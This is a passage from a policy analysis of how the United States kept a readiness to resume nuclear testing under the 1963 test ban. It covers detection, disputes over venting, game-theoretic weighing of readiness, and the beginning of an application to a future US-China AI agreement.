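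The government maintains what skills it can through other experiments. By May 2024 it had carried out 34 subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Officials want to hold three a year by the end of this decade. Scientists have also practised by setting up large underground experiments at the site, including a series in granite between 2011 and 2016. Los Alamos has created an archive to preserve and digitise 75 years of notes, drawings and films. This programme is more active than the one Johnston had after 1969, but subcritical experiments give staff no practice in containing a nuclear explosion.

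Test readiness has had no separate budget since the 2010 financial year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, pays for it through larger programmes. It asked for $4.2 billion for the main one in 2026, most of which would have been needed even if nobody ever intended to test again. The lack of a separate budget item protects readiness from the sort of cut that officials made in 1969, but it also prevents Congress from seeing what readiness costs or telling when it is declining.

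There has been no pressing technical reason to resume testing. By 2020, the laboratory directors had reported every year for 24 years that they did not need a nuclear test to certify their weapons. In August 2024, the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

### The presidential order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had told the Defense Department to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries, and that testing would begin immediately.

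Specialists could not tell what Trump had ordered. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms-control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department conducts nuclear explosions, while the military tests missiles. Russia had just announced tests of a new missile and an underwater drone, so Trump might have meant weapons like those. But the United States already tests parts of its warheads and regularly tests its missiles.

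Trump's officials did not clear this up. Vice President J.D. Vance said testing was a way to make sure the arsenal worked, then added that it did work. On 31 October, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth called "resuming testing" a responsible step. In an interview broadcast around the same time, Trump said, "If we have 'em, we have to test 'em", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). On 2 November, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that a television interviewer then asked whether people in Nevada should expect a mushroom cloud, and Wright told him not to worry.

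Meanwhile, the NNSA, which is part of Wright's department, prepared a memo for him on how long a test would take. According to one of CNN's sources, the memo estimated that getting scientifically useful data would take at least 36 months, and longer if environmental groups sued. The administration could probably test sooner if it wanted "to just make the ground shake", but that test would only send a political signal.

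During Trump's first term, the administration debated whether an explosive test would give it more leverage in arms talks with Russia and China, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). An explosion without instruments might be enough for that purpose, and it would take less than 36 months to arrange.

The planners of the 1960s would also have had trouble with Trump's order because their timetable started from GO, which had to be a clear authorisation. His announcement did not say whether he wanted an explosive test, or where, and it was addressed to a department that does not conduct such tests. It was therefore unclear whether the timetable had started. If it started that day, the official range of 24 to 36 months would put a test between October 2027 and October 2028.

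As of mid-December 2025, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether the policy had changed. When asked on 21 January 2026 whether he agreed with a return to testing, Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, replied that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president, who would make the decision (Salem, 2026, *NNSA's Williams*).

By 30 September 2026, the administration had still not announced a nuclear explosion. That day, NNSA (2026) reported a large underground experiment in Nevada that used only chemical explosives. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) explains that the experiment was meant to help the United States recognise decoupled tests, a kind of hidden test that China is alleged to be carrying out. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large cavity, which weakens the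 tremors that would reveal it.

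## Detecting violations and deciding whether to resume

The rockets and aircraft of Safeguard C were useful only if someone detected a banned Soviet test and a president decided that it mattered. Safeguard D funded detection, but no safeguard covered the president's decision, which proved harder than detecting a test.

### What the United States could detect

The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) was already running a worldwide detection network in 1963. The National Security Archive lists its methods as acoustic, seismic, electromagnetic and radiological. Radioactive debris caught in filters is the best proof that an explosion was nuclear, though the wind may take days to carry it there.

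In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, written in 1961, the physicist James Fisk told Kennedy's disarmament adviser what the network should be able to do by 1965. The table combines his forecast with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's July 1963 estimate of what the Soviets might do undetected.

| Place of explosion | What the network should detect | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| In the air over the Soviet Union or China | About 5 kilotons, with a probability of 60 to 90 per cent | Smaller explosions |
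| In the air elsewhere | About 20 kilotons, with the same probability | An occasional test high above the southern hemisphere |
| Under water | Larger explosions | Tests of about a kiloton |
| In deep space | Little, before satellites | An occasional very large test |
| Underground (legal) | 1 to 2 kilotons in the Soviet Union or China, if the device sat tightly in rock | Proof that a tremor was not an earthquake |

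A violator's overall odds were worse than these, because weapon designers usually need several tests. If the network had a 60 per cent chance of detecting each test, independently of the others, three tests would all go undetected only about 6 per cent of the time. An August 1963 paper that the State Department later published concluded that a violator who wanted to be confident of escaping detection would have to keep to very low kiloton yields.

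Deep space was the main gap in detection. McNamara conceded to senators that the Soviets might hide a test 20 million miles away. But he said such a test would take years to prepare and up to a year to carry out, and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Time's *Defense*.

Satellites narrowed the gap. A Space Force history dates the joint programme, called Vela, to December 1960 and the first launch to 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty took effect. The early satellites were designed to detect radiation from explosions in space. Later ones were also designed to detect the flash of a bomb in the atmosphere, according to Sandia National Laboratories. By 1984 the twelve Vela satellites had returned data on about 40 events, according to *VELA*, a review of the programme. Los Alamos, which built instruments for the satellites, also counted the work towards Safeguard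 C, listing readiness to resume banned tests among the programme's aims.

The United States secretly supplied equipment for British-run ground stations under a programme called Clear Sky. The sites proposed in 1964 and 1965 included South Africa, Mauritius, Pakistan, Fiji and Australia, which would help cover the southern hemisphere.

### Leaving on three months' notice

Article IV lets a government judge for itself whether "extraordinary events" justify leaving on three months' notice. The government does not have to prove that the events happened or even name them, and no court or council reviews its decision.

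The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the treaty's withdrawal clause "a satisfactory means of escape" in August 1963. But if the Soviet Union had abrogated the treaty abruptly, as they feared, it would have ignored the clause, and it could have repeated its 65-day test series of 1961 before an American notice period ran out.

Kennedy said the United States could resume testing "forthwith" after a Soviet violation. On that reading, the treaty's three-month notice period applied only if the United States withdrew for some other reason. The wait would hardly have mattered after 1969 anyway, because by then the testers needed more than three months to prepare.

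An open abrogation would at least have left no doubt about what had happened. Secret testing would probably have progressed more slowly, giving the United States time to respond, but officials might have spent that time arguing about whether any testing had occurred.

### The Chiefs' warning about evidence

The Joint Chiefs expected that argument. In their July memorandum, they cited the government's recent trouble responding to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests in June 1963. Unless a violation was flagrant, they wrote, "a degree of ambiguity probably will always exist".

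They thought a president who wanted to withdraw would first need American experts to agree that a violation had occurred. He would then need evidence clear and "usable" enough to convince world opinion, a higher standard because a government may be unwilling to reveal its best intelligence. Finally, he would have to show that the violation harmed American security enough to justify leaving, while friendly and neutral governments pressed him to overlook it.

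The Chiefs proposed treating "reasonable evidence" of a banned test as prima facie proof of a violation, which would stand unless someone rebutted it. This would have shortened the argument among experts, but it would not have persuaded allies or shown that a small violation did any harm. In August the Chiefs still wanted to be able to withdraw on reasonable evidence but no longer mentioned prima facie proof.

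### The Soviet explosion of January 1965

The first serious dispute came 15 months after the treaty took effect, over whether venting (leakage) from an underground explosion had broken the rule against sending debris across a border.

On 15 January 1965, American seismometers recorded an explosion near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and AFTAC then collected debris from it in the Far East. Senior officials met on 19 January. John McCone, the director of the CIA, was sure that the Soviets had violated the treaty. Seaborg wanted to say publicly that they had not. Most people at the meeting thought the debris had leaked by accident.

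They also expected Japan to detect and announce the debris, so they decided to make their own announcement first. That evening the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) reported "a certain amount of venting", said that nobody would receive a measurable dose, and added that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. The statement mentioned the treaty but did not allege a violation.

The Soviet reply of 25 January admitted a leak but called the amount so insignificant that fallout beyond Soviet borders "should be excluded". Rusk told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that debris had clearly crossed the border. American officials considered a much sterner note warning that this must not happen again. Seaborg objected that American tests leaked too, including a recent one called Pike that nobody fully understood. He felt caught between a strict reading of the treaty and the promise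 of vigorous underground testing. Better detection under Safeguard D would find more leaks, and punishing them severely would have made Safeguard A harder to carry out.

Moscow complained in turn about an experimental rocket reactor in Nevada, which the AEC had deliberately let run out of control and destroy itself on 12 January. The Americans said this was a safety experiment and nothing like a nuclear explosion. Dobrynin was plainly unconvinced and replied that the treaty banned "any other nuclear explosion", according to notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. He also suggested that the Soviet and American events might be similar, because both could have been accidents.

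Soviet engineers set off a 140-kiloton nuclear explosion 178 metres underground to blast a reservoir in the dry bed of the Chagan River (Nordyke 1998, *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*). The crater was 408 metres wide, and about a fifth of the radioactivity escaped.

Warner (1965), in *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, records that on 4 February Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called the test a deliberate violation. He was closer to the truth than the officials who thought it was an accident, since the Soviets had meant to break the surface. However, Nordyke does not show that they meant debris to reach Japan. The detection network found the test's location, approximate size and debris within four days, but it could not reveal the purpose, which should have affected the response. If the test was an accident, later tests needed deeper holes, and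 if it was meant to create a reservoir, the two sides needed to talk about peaceful explosions. A weapons test designed to get around the treaty might have been a reason to prepare to resume testing.

### Two decades of private complaints

American underground tests leaked too. Hansard (1964) records Frank Allaun, a British member of parliament, saying that 10 of 51 recent American tests had leaked. The foreign secretary replied that he had asked Washington for the facts. Leaks that stayed inside the United States did not break the treaty, but some spread beyond its borders. In April 1966, a test called Pin Stripe released a cloud of radioactive gas that drifted towards the Midwest, and officials in Nevada took a herd of dairy cows off fresh grass. The Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* called it a "tragic incident".

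The worst American case was Baneberry, on 18 December 1970. The explosion opened a crack 315 feet long and released a cloud that rose to 8,000 feet. Radiation contaminated 86 workers, and Canada detected particles on its side of the border. Canadian diplomats raised the matter but did not formally protest. When Dobrynin raised it, an American official handed him a note about Soviet tests that had leaked the same month.

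The two governments also disagreed about what the rule meant. American officials had drafted the words "radioactive debris" in 1962, and negotiators never seriously discussed them. Soviet officials later took the words to mean only particles, while the Americans included gases. After a large Soviet underground test leaked in October 1966 and another test leaked that December, the Americans proposed talks to settle the meaning. Dobrynin said his government would consider it, but he asked the Americans to stop raising such incidents because opponents of the treaty could exploit them.

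Both sides mostly avoided publicity after that. In December 1971 an American diplomat, Holsey Handyside, told a British colleague that there had been six Soviet leaks in a year. Washington kept complaining because it wanted a record to show Congress and hoped the Soviets would seal their tests better. But it valued the "gentlemen's agreement" against publicity, since news of leaks encouraged opposition to all nuclear testing.

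The private complaints became sharper but no more effective. In June 1975 American diplomats told Moscow that it had to succeed in complying and that taking measures to comply was not enough, according to the State Department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State* (1975). That December they protested about three more explosions, in addition to 19 they had already raised, and called them "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty, according to the State Department's *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State* (1975).

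Moscow took almost four months to answer. Its reply, as reported in *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976), denied that any radioactive "particles" had left Soviet territory. It then complained that radioactive "products" (a broader word that could include gases) from two American tests had crossed the US border. In the same telegram, the State Department reminded American diplomats that their December note had stopped short of directly accusing the Soviets of a violation. Washington did not publicly acknowledge its years of secret protests until May 1986.

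### Why neither side resumed atmospheric tests

The Soviets usually learned nothing from a leaking underground test that they could not have learned legally from a better-sealed one. A leak therefore did not meet the last of the Chiefs' criteria, which was serious harm to American security. Resuming atmospheric tests in response would also have released far more fallout than the leak.

Both governments wanted to continue testing underground, and a public quarrel over leaks could have threatened that. This probably explains their restraint better than fear of each other's readiness does. American officials handled Soviet leaks in much the same way even as American readiness changed. The Chagan explosion came at about the time the United States was completing its two-month restart capability, and leaks continued through the 1970s as that capability declined.

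Restraint had a drawback, because private notes gave the Soviets little reason to prevent leaks. The National Security Archive finds that they put no major resources into doing so. The Americans improved their methods, but mainly because the Baneberry leak had frightened them.

Atmospheric tests by other countries did not lead the United States to resume its own, either. When a Chinese test dropped fallout on American territory in 1976, the State Department complained. A Chinese diplomat replied that the United States had "no credentials to raise this question". China had never signed the treaty, so its test was not a violation, but the episode shows that Washington did not treat every atmospheric test as a reason to resume.

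### What a trigger has to settle

If any debris crossing a border had justified resumption, the United States could have resumed testing in 1965, after a Soviet nuclear explosion intended to create a reservoir. By the end of 1975, 22 Soviet explosions would have met that standard, and the Soviet Union could have cited the American Baneberry test. A rule that allowed resumption only after an openly declared breakout would never have been used, but it also would not have allowed a response to a successful series of secret tests. A trigger therefore has to take account of how much the violator gains, as well as whether it broke the agreement.

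The parties should also agree beforehand which measurements are enough to establish a violation and whether, for example, gas counts as debris. One kind of signal might be enough to justify questioning the other government, while a formal finding might require two independent kinds, such as seismic records and debris. The accused government needs a chance to explain by a set deadline. In 1976 the Soviet answer took longer to arrive than the treaty's notice period.

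The people who judge the evidence should not have a stake in the result. Seaborg knew more about underground explosions than almost anyone else at the meetings of January 1965, but he also ran the test programme that a strict ruling would have restricted. A technical panel could decide what had happened and how sure it was, leaving the president to decide what to do. Allies may also expect a say. Britain wanted the agreement on monitoring stations to include consultation about suspected violations. The Americans objected to linking the two and settled for a separate note promising immediate consultation.

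Most suspected violations call for a response short of resumption. The last column of the table below shows how much evidence each step might need, though neither government adopted such a scale.

| Response | Precedent | Evidence that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Private request for an explanation | Rusk to Dobrynin, January 1965 | One unexplained signal |
| Public statement of the facts | AEC, 19 January 1965 | A confirmed measurement |
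| Better detection | New monitoring stations, 1964–65 | A suspicion that existing sensors cannot settle |
| Talks about the rule | American proposal, January 1967; no known result | Repeated incidents with a disputed meaning |
| Formal protest | American note, December 1975 | Several confirmed breaches |
| Recalling crews and moving equipment | Preparations of autumn 1961 | Reasonable evidence of a deliberate banned test |
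| Notice of withdrawal | None | Strong evidence of a violation with military value |
| Resumed atmospheric testing | April 1962, after the moratorium collapsed | Open breakout, or a proven series whose gains permitted tests cannot offset |

The Chiefs' prima facie rule fits the middle of this scale best. Recalling crews on reasonable evidence would shorten the restart time while the investigation continued. If the suspicion proved wrong, the government could reverse the recall, but not an atmospheric test.

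### Alleged hidden tests today

Governments now argue mostly about explosions that may be too small or too well muffled to identify. *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection by the website Arms Control Wonk, covers these disputes. In 2019 at least part of the US intelligence community concluded that Russia was conducting very low-yield tests. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that China might be doing the same, but the website's specialists objected that the State Department report behind the story did not quite say that. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of conducting decoupled (muffled) tests, including one on 22 June 2020.

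Fisk's forecast of one to two kilotons assumed a device packed tightly in rock, so it does not apply to a decoupled test, in which the device is set off in a large cavity. If the cavity stays sealed, there is also no escaped debris to detect.

In its September 2026 experiment on this problem, NNSA used radioactive tracers alongside the chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada site. Instruments recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, while samplers looked for escaping tracers. Scientists will use the results to check their models of the signals a muffled explosion sends outside. This should help them interpret the next suspicious tremor and may help them reinterpret old recordings, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody took in 2020.

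In 1965 the United States publicly reported the Chagan explosion four days after it happened, and its evidence was debris that Japan could also collect. DiNanno made his accusation more than five years after the alleged test, which also falls outside the 1963 treaty. China and the United States have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it.

Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" makes such findings a possible trigger for US tests, but it does not specify how certain the findings must be or what an equal response would be. If China did explode a small device in a cavity, the closest match would be a similarly small underground test, and other governments might have just as much trouble confirming it.

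## Judging whether readiness strengthens or weakens an agreement

The Chagan explosion of 1965 showed that detecting a test does not reveal why the other side carried it out. A government therefore has to decide how ready to be without knowing whether its counterpart means to comply. Readiness protects it against a counterpart that cheats, but an honest counterpart may see the same bases and crews as a threat and decide that complying has become too risky.

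*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, set out the usual standard for judging such measures. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, lists their three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of arms competition, and to limit the violence of a war if it comes. Readiness may reduce the risks, but it adds to the costs. Schelling had already complained in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) that American officials talked as though disarmament could only save money.

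### How readiness can support an agreement

When a state tries to make itself safer, it often makes its rivals less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, analyses it with two games in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In the Stag Hunt, all the hunters would rather catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off will chase a rabbit instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting even when the other cooperates, so a rational player who plays only once will defect. Players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely may cooperate.

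Jervis argues that each player would give up the power to defect if the others lost it too. If the others keep it, "it is in the actor's interest to retain the power to defect." Both superpowers kept that power under the 1963 test ban.

Fear of being cheated contributes most to the security dilemma, so anything that makes cheating less harmful to the victim should make cooperation easier. Jervis writes that states able to survive being cheated "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor on the continent to show its intentions because the sea protected it. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in their affairs. A president with test crews on standby would be in something like Britain's position, and could wait for a second debris sample before doing anything drastic.

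A secure way out can also persuade people to stay. Jervis discusses a 1970s plan to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, because nobody would have to rush to sell before everyone else did.

Withdrawal clauses may encourage governments to join treaties for the same reason. Finke cites Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, who examined 86 international agreements. A notice period of four months was at the 28th percentile, so the 1963 treaty's three months was relatively short. Finke adds that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. Readiness makes the right to withdraw more useful, because a government that leaves can then resume the activity the agreement restricted.

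Readiness may also deter cheating. Writers on nuclear abolition have developed this argument furthest, because a state that secretly rebuilt even a few bombs might gain a great deal. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, suggests that disarmed powers could deter one another by making clear they would promptly match any rearmament. In a Hudson Institute paper, Christopher Ford calls production capacity kept for this purpose "countervailing reconstitution" and thinks it deserves consideration. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), wants an abolition treaty to include clear rules on how the major powers might rearm after a violation.

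Readiness to resume deters a breakout only if the other side knows about it and believes it would be used. It can limit the damage after a breakout even without that knowledge or belief, and the events of 1961 better support keeping it for this purpose. Readiness can also reassure sceptics at home, as it did the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1963.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a theoretical result that seems to make readiness unnecessary. It models one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In the model, if monitoring is good enough and reveals no military secrets, the two can always make a deal, even if the first state could arm quickly and the monitoring state could respond only slowly. If the first state cheats, the monitoring state finds out at once and responds no more slowly than it would have without a deal, so it has lost nothing by signing.

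The American rundown of 1959 to 1961 shows how that reasoning can fail, because an agreement can itself slow the victim's response. By the time the United States had to respond, it had dissolved its Pacific task force and handed over Eniwetok, so it did not respond as it would have without the moratorium. Readiness is one way to make Coe and Vaynman's assumption true, and the assumption requires only that the government could restart about as fast as if it had never signed.

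### How readiness can damage an agreement

In Jervis's account of the Stag Hunt, a hunter can ruin the hunt just by saying that the others may defect. This gives them a reason to expect that he will defect, which makes them more likely to defect too. Kennedy voiced such a doubt in public when he promised to stay ready to resume tests.

Governments tend to underestimate this effect because they know their own intentions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the new North Atlantic Treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a common error: officials assume the other side knows their arms are defensive, so they take any objection as proof of aggression. They therefore see money as the only drawback of arms. Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s when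 it treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances who needed reassurance, and Jervis says this policy helped to destroy Europe.

Preparations are most dangerous when they look the same as the first steps of an attack. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints passages from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) on the mobilisations of 1914. Railways could carry an army to the border in days, to attack or defend, and a country that stopped mobilising halfway was worse off than before it started. Schelling saw the same problem in missiles that crews had to fuel before launch. If the fuel began to dissipate, a government would soon have to fire its readied missiles or become less ready than before.

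Schelling applied this to disarmament. He argued that if nobody had nuclear weapons, differences in how fast countries can rearm could be decisive, and a country would win a war by "winning the rearmament race". In his 2009 article he predicted that in such a world a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and have one another's facilities targeted for destruction, so every crisis would become a nuclear crisis.

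Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overestimated what a few bombs could achieve. Powers that had agreed to disarm would already have concluded that the weapons were not decisive, and would have arranged a conventional military response to any violation. Bollfrass accepted that responsible governments would have plans to rearm, but thought they would weigh the costs before using them. This reply depends heavily on the political conditions Bollfrass expects disarmament to require, but governments might later lose trust in one another and still have plans to rearm.

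Neither argument applies directly to a test ban. In 1963 both superpowers kept their arsenals, so a government that restarted atmospheric tests a few months late would still have had enough weapons to deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also judged that the United States was clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war. Schelling's warning applies most to agreements where the first party to restart could gain a decisive lead and use it to stop the others.

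A quick restart can also make an agreement harder to monitor. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that might arm will comply without inspectors only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught and punished. S is the surplus that both sides lose if the deal collapses, and δ, slightly less than one, discounts the future. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

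A state that keeps crews and equipment on standby has a higher λ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.99, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If λ is 0.05, the watching state needs only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If readiness raises λ to 0.2, the required chance rises to about 62 per cent. When one side stays ready as insurance, the other may therefore have to demand much closer monitoring.

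States may reject closer monitoring because inspectors can discover military secrets as well as violations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see in the dockyards. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models, and Britain opposed inspections that would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Restart capacity is therefore least troublesome when restarting would be slow and easy to see from outside.

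Iraq in the 1990s is a harsher example. It had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still had the experts to rebuild them, and it planned to do so once sanctions ended. Washington wanted highly intrusive inspections partly because Iraq had kept this expertise. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because they could help the United States overthrow him, while American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

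Inspectors can also have standby capacity, which should not alarm anyone. In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recommended giving an agreement, such as a suspension of nuclear tests, a larger inspection system than it needed. In a crisis, the spare inspectors and radio links could help each side prove that it was not preparing to attack. Ordinary inspection mostly relies on finding no evidence of cheating, but frightened governments need positive evidence of what the other side is doing, and they have no time to set up a system to provide it.

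Readiness may also create a lobby for resumption. Jervis warns that states find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake. In the American case, the people who used underground tests under Safeguard A became a strong lobby against a comprehensive ban, but the AEC and the Pentagon themselves cut the atmospheric readiness programme in 1969. An idle capability seems to attract fewer defenders than an activity that regularly produces results.

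### A simple test

A government can weigh these effects by comparing two versions of the same agreement, one with a readiness programme and one without. Readiness pays if

(1 − q)(b0·U − b1·R) > c + q·e·V

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the counterpart is sincere | 0.7 |
| b0 | Chance that an insincere counterpart breaks out if the government is not ready | 0.5 |
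| b1 | The same chance if the government is ready | 0.3 |
| U | Loss if a breakout catches the government unready | 100 |
| R | Loss if a breakout finds it ready | 40 |
| c | Cost of readiness | 3 |
| e | Chance that readiness drives a sincere counterpart away | 0.05 |
| V | Value of the agreement with a sincere counterpart | 80 |

The left side is the expected saving from readiness against an insincere counterpart. Without readiness, the government expects to lose 0.5 × 100, or 50, to such a counterpart. With readiness, it expects to lose 0.3 × 40, or 12. The difference is 38, and the chance that the counterpart is insincere is 0.3, so the expected saving is 11.4. On the right side, readiness costs 3 in money, and the risk of driving away a sincere counterpart adds an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.05 × 80, or 2.8. The total of 5.8 is less than 11.4, so readiness is worthwhile.

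The answer changes if the government trusts its counterpart more. With the other numbers unchanged, readiness stops being worthwhile when q exceeds about 0.83, because the event it insures against becomes less likely and the risk of offending an honest partner grows. It also stops being worthwhile when e exceeds 0.15.

| Change from the example | Saving | Cost | Does readiness pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
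| None | 11.4 | 5.8 | Yes |
| The counterpart is very probably sincere (q = 0.9) | 3.8 | 6.6 | No |
| Readiness alarms sincere counterparts more (e = 0.2) | 11.4 | 14.2 | No |
| Readiness does not deter (b1 = 0.5) | 9.0 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Readiness deters but does not limit the damage (R = 100) | 6.0 | 5.8 | Barely |
| Readiness provokes an insincere counterpart (b1 = 0.8) | 5.4 | 5.8 | No |
| Better detection halves both breakout chances (b0 = 0.25, b1 = 0.15) | 5.7 | 5.8 | No |

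In this example, readiness can be justified without deterrence, for which there is little evidence. The case depends much more on whether readiness would limit the damage. A capability that needs six months to answer a 65-day test series may leave R close to U.

The last row of the table reflects Schelling's point about missiles that warning and the ability to survive a surprise attack can partly replace each other and compete for the same money. Detection under Safeguard D and readiness under Safeguard C had a similar relationship. If better sensors discourage cheating, the government has less need to insure against it. But better sensors also give the government more time to respond, which is useful only if it has kept the ability to respond.

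The test assumes an agreement, but readiness may also affect whether a government should sign one. Suppose that the agreement is worth nothing if the counterpart is insincere but never breaks out. With the invented numbers, signing is then worthwhile only if q is above about 0.38 without readiness, or about 0.17 with it. This illustrates Jervis's point that a government that can withstand being cheated can make agreements with partners it trusts less. Readiness also has a value that the formula leaves out, since sceptics at home may block an agreement that lacks it.

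The cost must cover the same period as the chances of a breakout. If 3 is the cost for one year and the other numbers cover the whole life of the agreement, the total cost exceeds the benefit in the third year. If all the numbers describe one period and the chances repeat, the government should also update q as time passes. An insincere counterpart with a 30 per cent chance of breaking out in each period will probably do so eventually. After three periods without a breakout, q rises from 0.7 to about 0.87, and readiness is no longer worth its cost.

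That gives some support to the officials who cut Safeguard C in 1969, after six years without a Soviet atmospheric test. But the argument fails if an insincere government is patient. If it plans to break the agreement once its rival has lost interest, it will comply fully until then, so its compliance is not evidence of sincerity. The Joint Chiefs worried about this in 1963 when they warned of euphoria.

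The hardest number to estimate is e. A government can calculate what a test site costs and debate the military value of a breakout, but it rarely learns what an honest rival would have done in different circumstances. It is also likely to underestimate e, for the reasons Jervis gives.

### How Moscow and Beijing reacted

Kennedy made his promises in public, and the Soviet Union still deposited its ratification a month later, on 10 October 1963. If Soviet leaders saw Safeguard C as preparation to cheat, they did not think it was reason enough to reject the treaty.

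In a letter to Kennedy on the day of the deposit, Khrushchev (1963, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*) welcomed the treaty and wrote that it had brought "a fresh spirit" into international affairs. He proposed further steps, including a non-aggression pact, nuclear-free zones, a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and measures against surprise attack. He did not mention the American safeguards. His silence is weak evidence, because Moscow radio was to broadcast the letter and Pravda was to print it. A leader presenting the treaty as a success was unlikely to complain in that letter that the other side was preparing to leave.

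Later Soviet behaviour also suggests that e was small. The Soviet Union stayed in the test ban after the United States reached its two-month restart time in 1965. In 1972, it signed the treaty limiting missile defences while the United States still had a standby site at Johnston.

The Soviet government had several reasons to tolerate Safeguard C. The treaty allowed preparations. Moscow could also continue testing underground, so it did not depend entirely on American good faith. The ability to restart testing could lead only to more tests and, unlike the mobilisations of 1914, did not provide a new means of attacking the other side.

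Readiness was tolerated in 1963, but that does not prove it was harmless in every way. As in 1961, preparations can give a government an excuse to resume tests even if they are not its motive. The formula has no term for a government that would have left anyway but can now more easily blame someone else.

Beijing had larger objections to the treaty than its concerns about what the United States might do at Johnston. Burr and Montford write that Chinese leaders saw the Soviet role in the talks as aimed against them. Deng Xiaoping, who was in talks with the Soviets during the negotiations, attacked their positions on a range of issues. W. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate on such an emotional subject.

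China had some reason for its suspicion. Kennedy's advisers had considered military action against its nuclear programme, and Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev might join in. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints and argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders were determined to test and would have rejected the treaty with or without the American safeguards, so their refusal is not evidence about e, which concerns a sincere party to the agreement.

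China did matter to the case for readiness, however. The Joint Chiefs had worded Safeguard C to cover tests essential to national security for any reason, and a new nuclear power outside the treaty might have been such a reason. The simple test considers only one counterpart. When there are several, a government might keep a restart capability because of a country that never signed, and a sincere partner might still assume the capability was aimed at them.

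### Whether the Soviet Union kept its own readiness

There is little evidence of a Soviet equivalent of Safeguard C. Burr and Montford recount that the Soviet military had pressed Khrushchev to break the moratorium in 1961. After 1963, underground tests kept Soviet weapon designers and instrument teams at work.

None of this shows that Moscow kept aircraft crews in training for atmospheric tests, stored the equipment or set a restart time. The Soviet Union may have had a programme like the American one, or may have relied on giving orders quickly and accepting more risk than the Americans would.

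Whether the Soviet Union copied the American programme matters for judging the danger that readiness provokes matching preparations. If it did not, the matching that critics fear did not happen here. If it did, two restart capabilities existed side by side for years without either government using them. Jervis notes that some American analysts around 1960 wanted the Soviets to protect their missiles better, because a rival that feels safe has less reason to strike first. By the same reasoning, a Soviet restart capability might have made Moscow less nervous about the American one, although it would also have shortened the warning Washington could expect before another Soviet test series like the one in 1961.

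## Designing a readiness-to-resume provision for an AI agreement

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a binding limit on developing it. A readiness provision would have to be part of a later restraint agreement between two governments that distrust each other. It would need to specify what each may keep to stay ready, and how inspectors can tell whether a government is only staying ready or has already restarted.

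### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The September 2026 summit in Washington between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump produced an incident channel and a plan to discuss AI's risks and benefits in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

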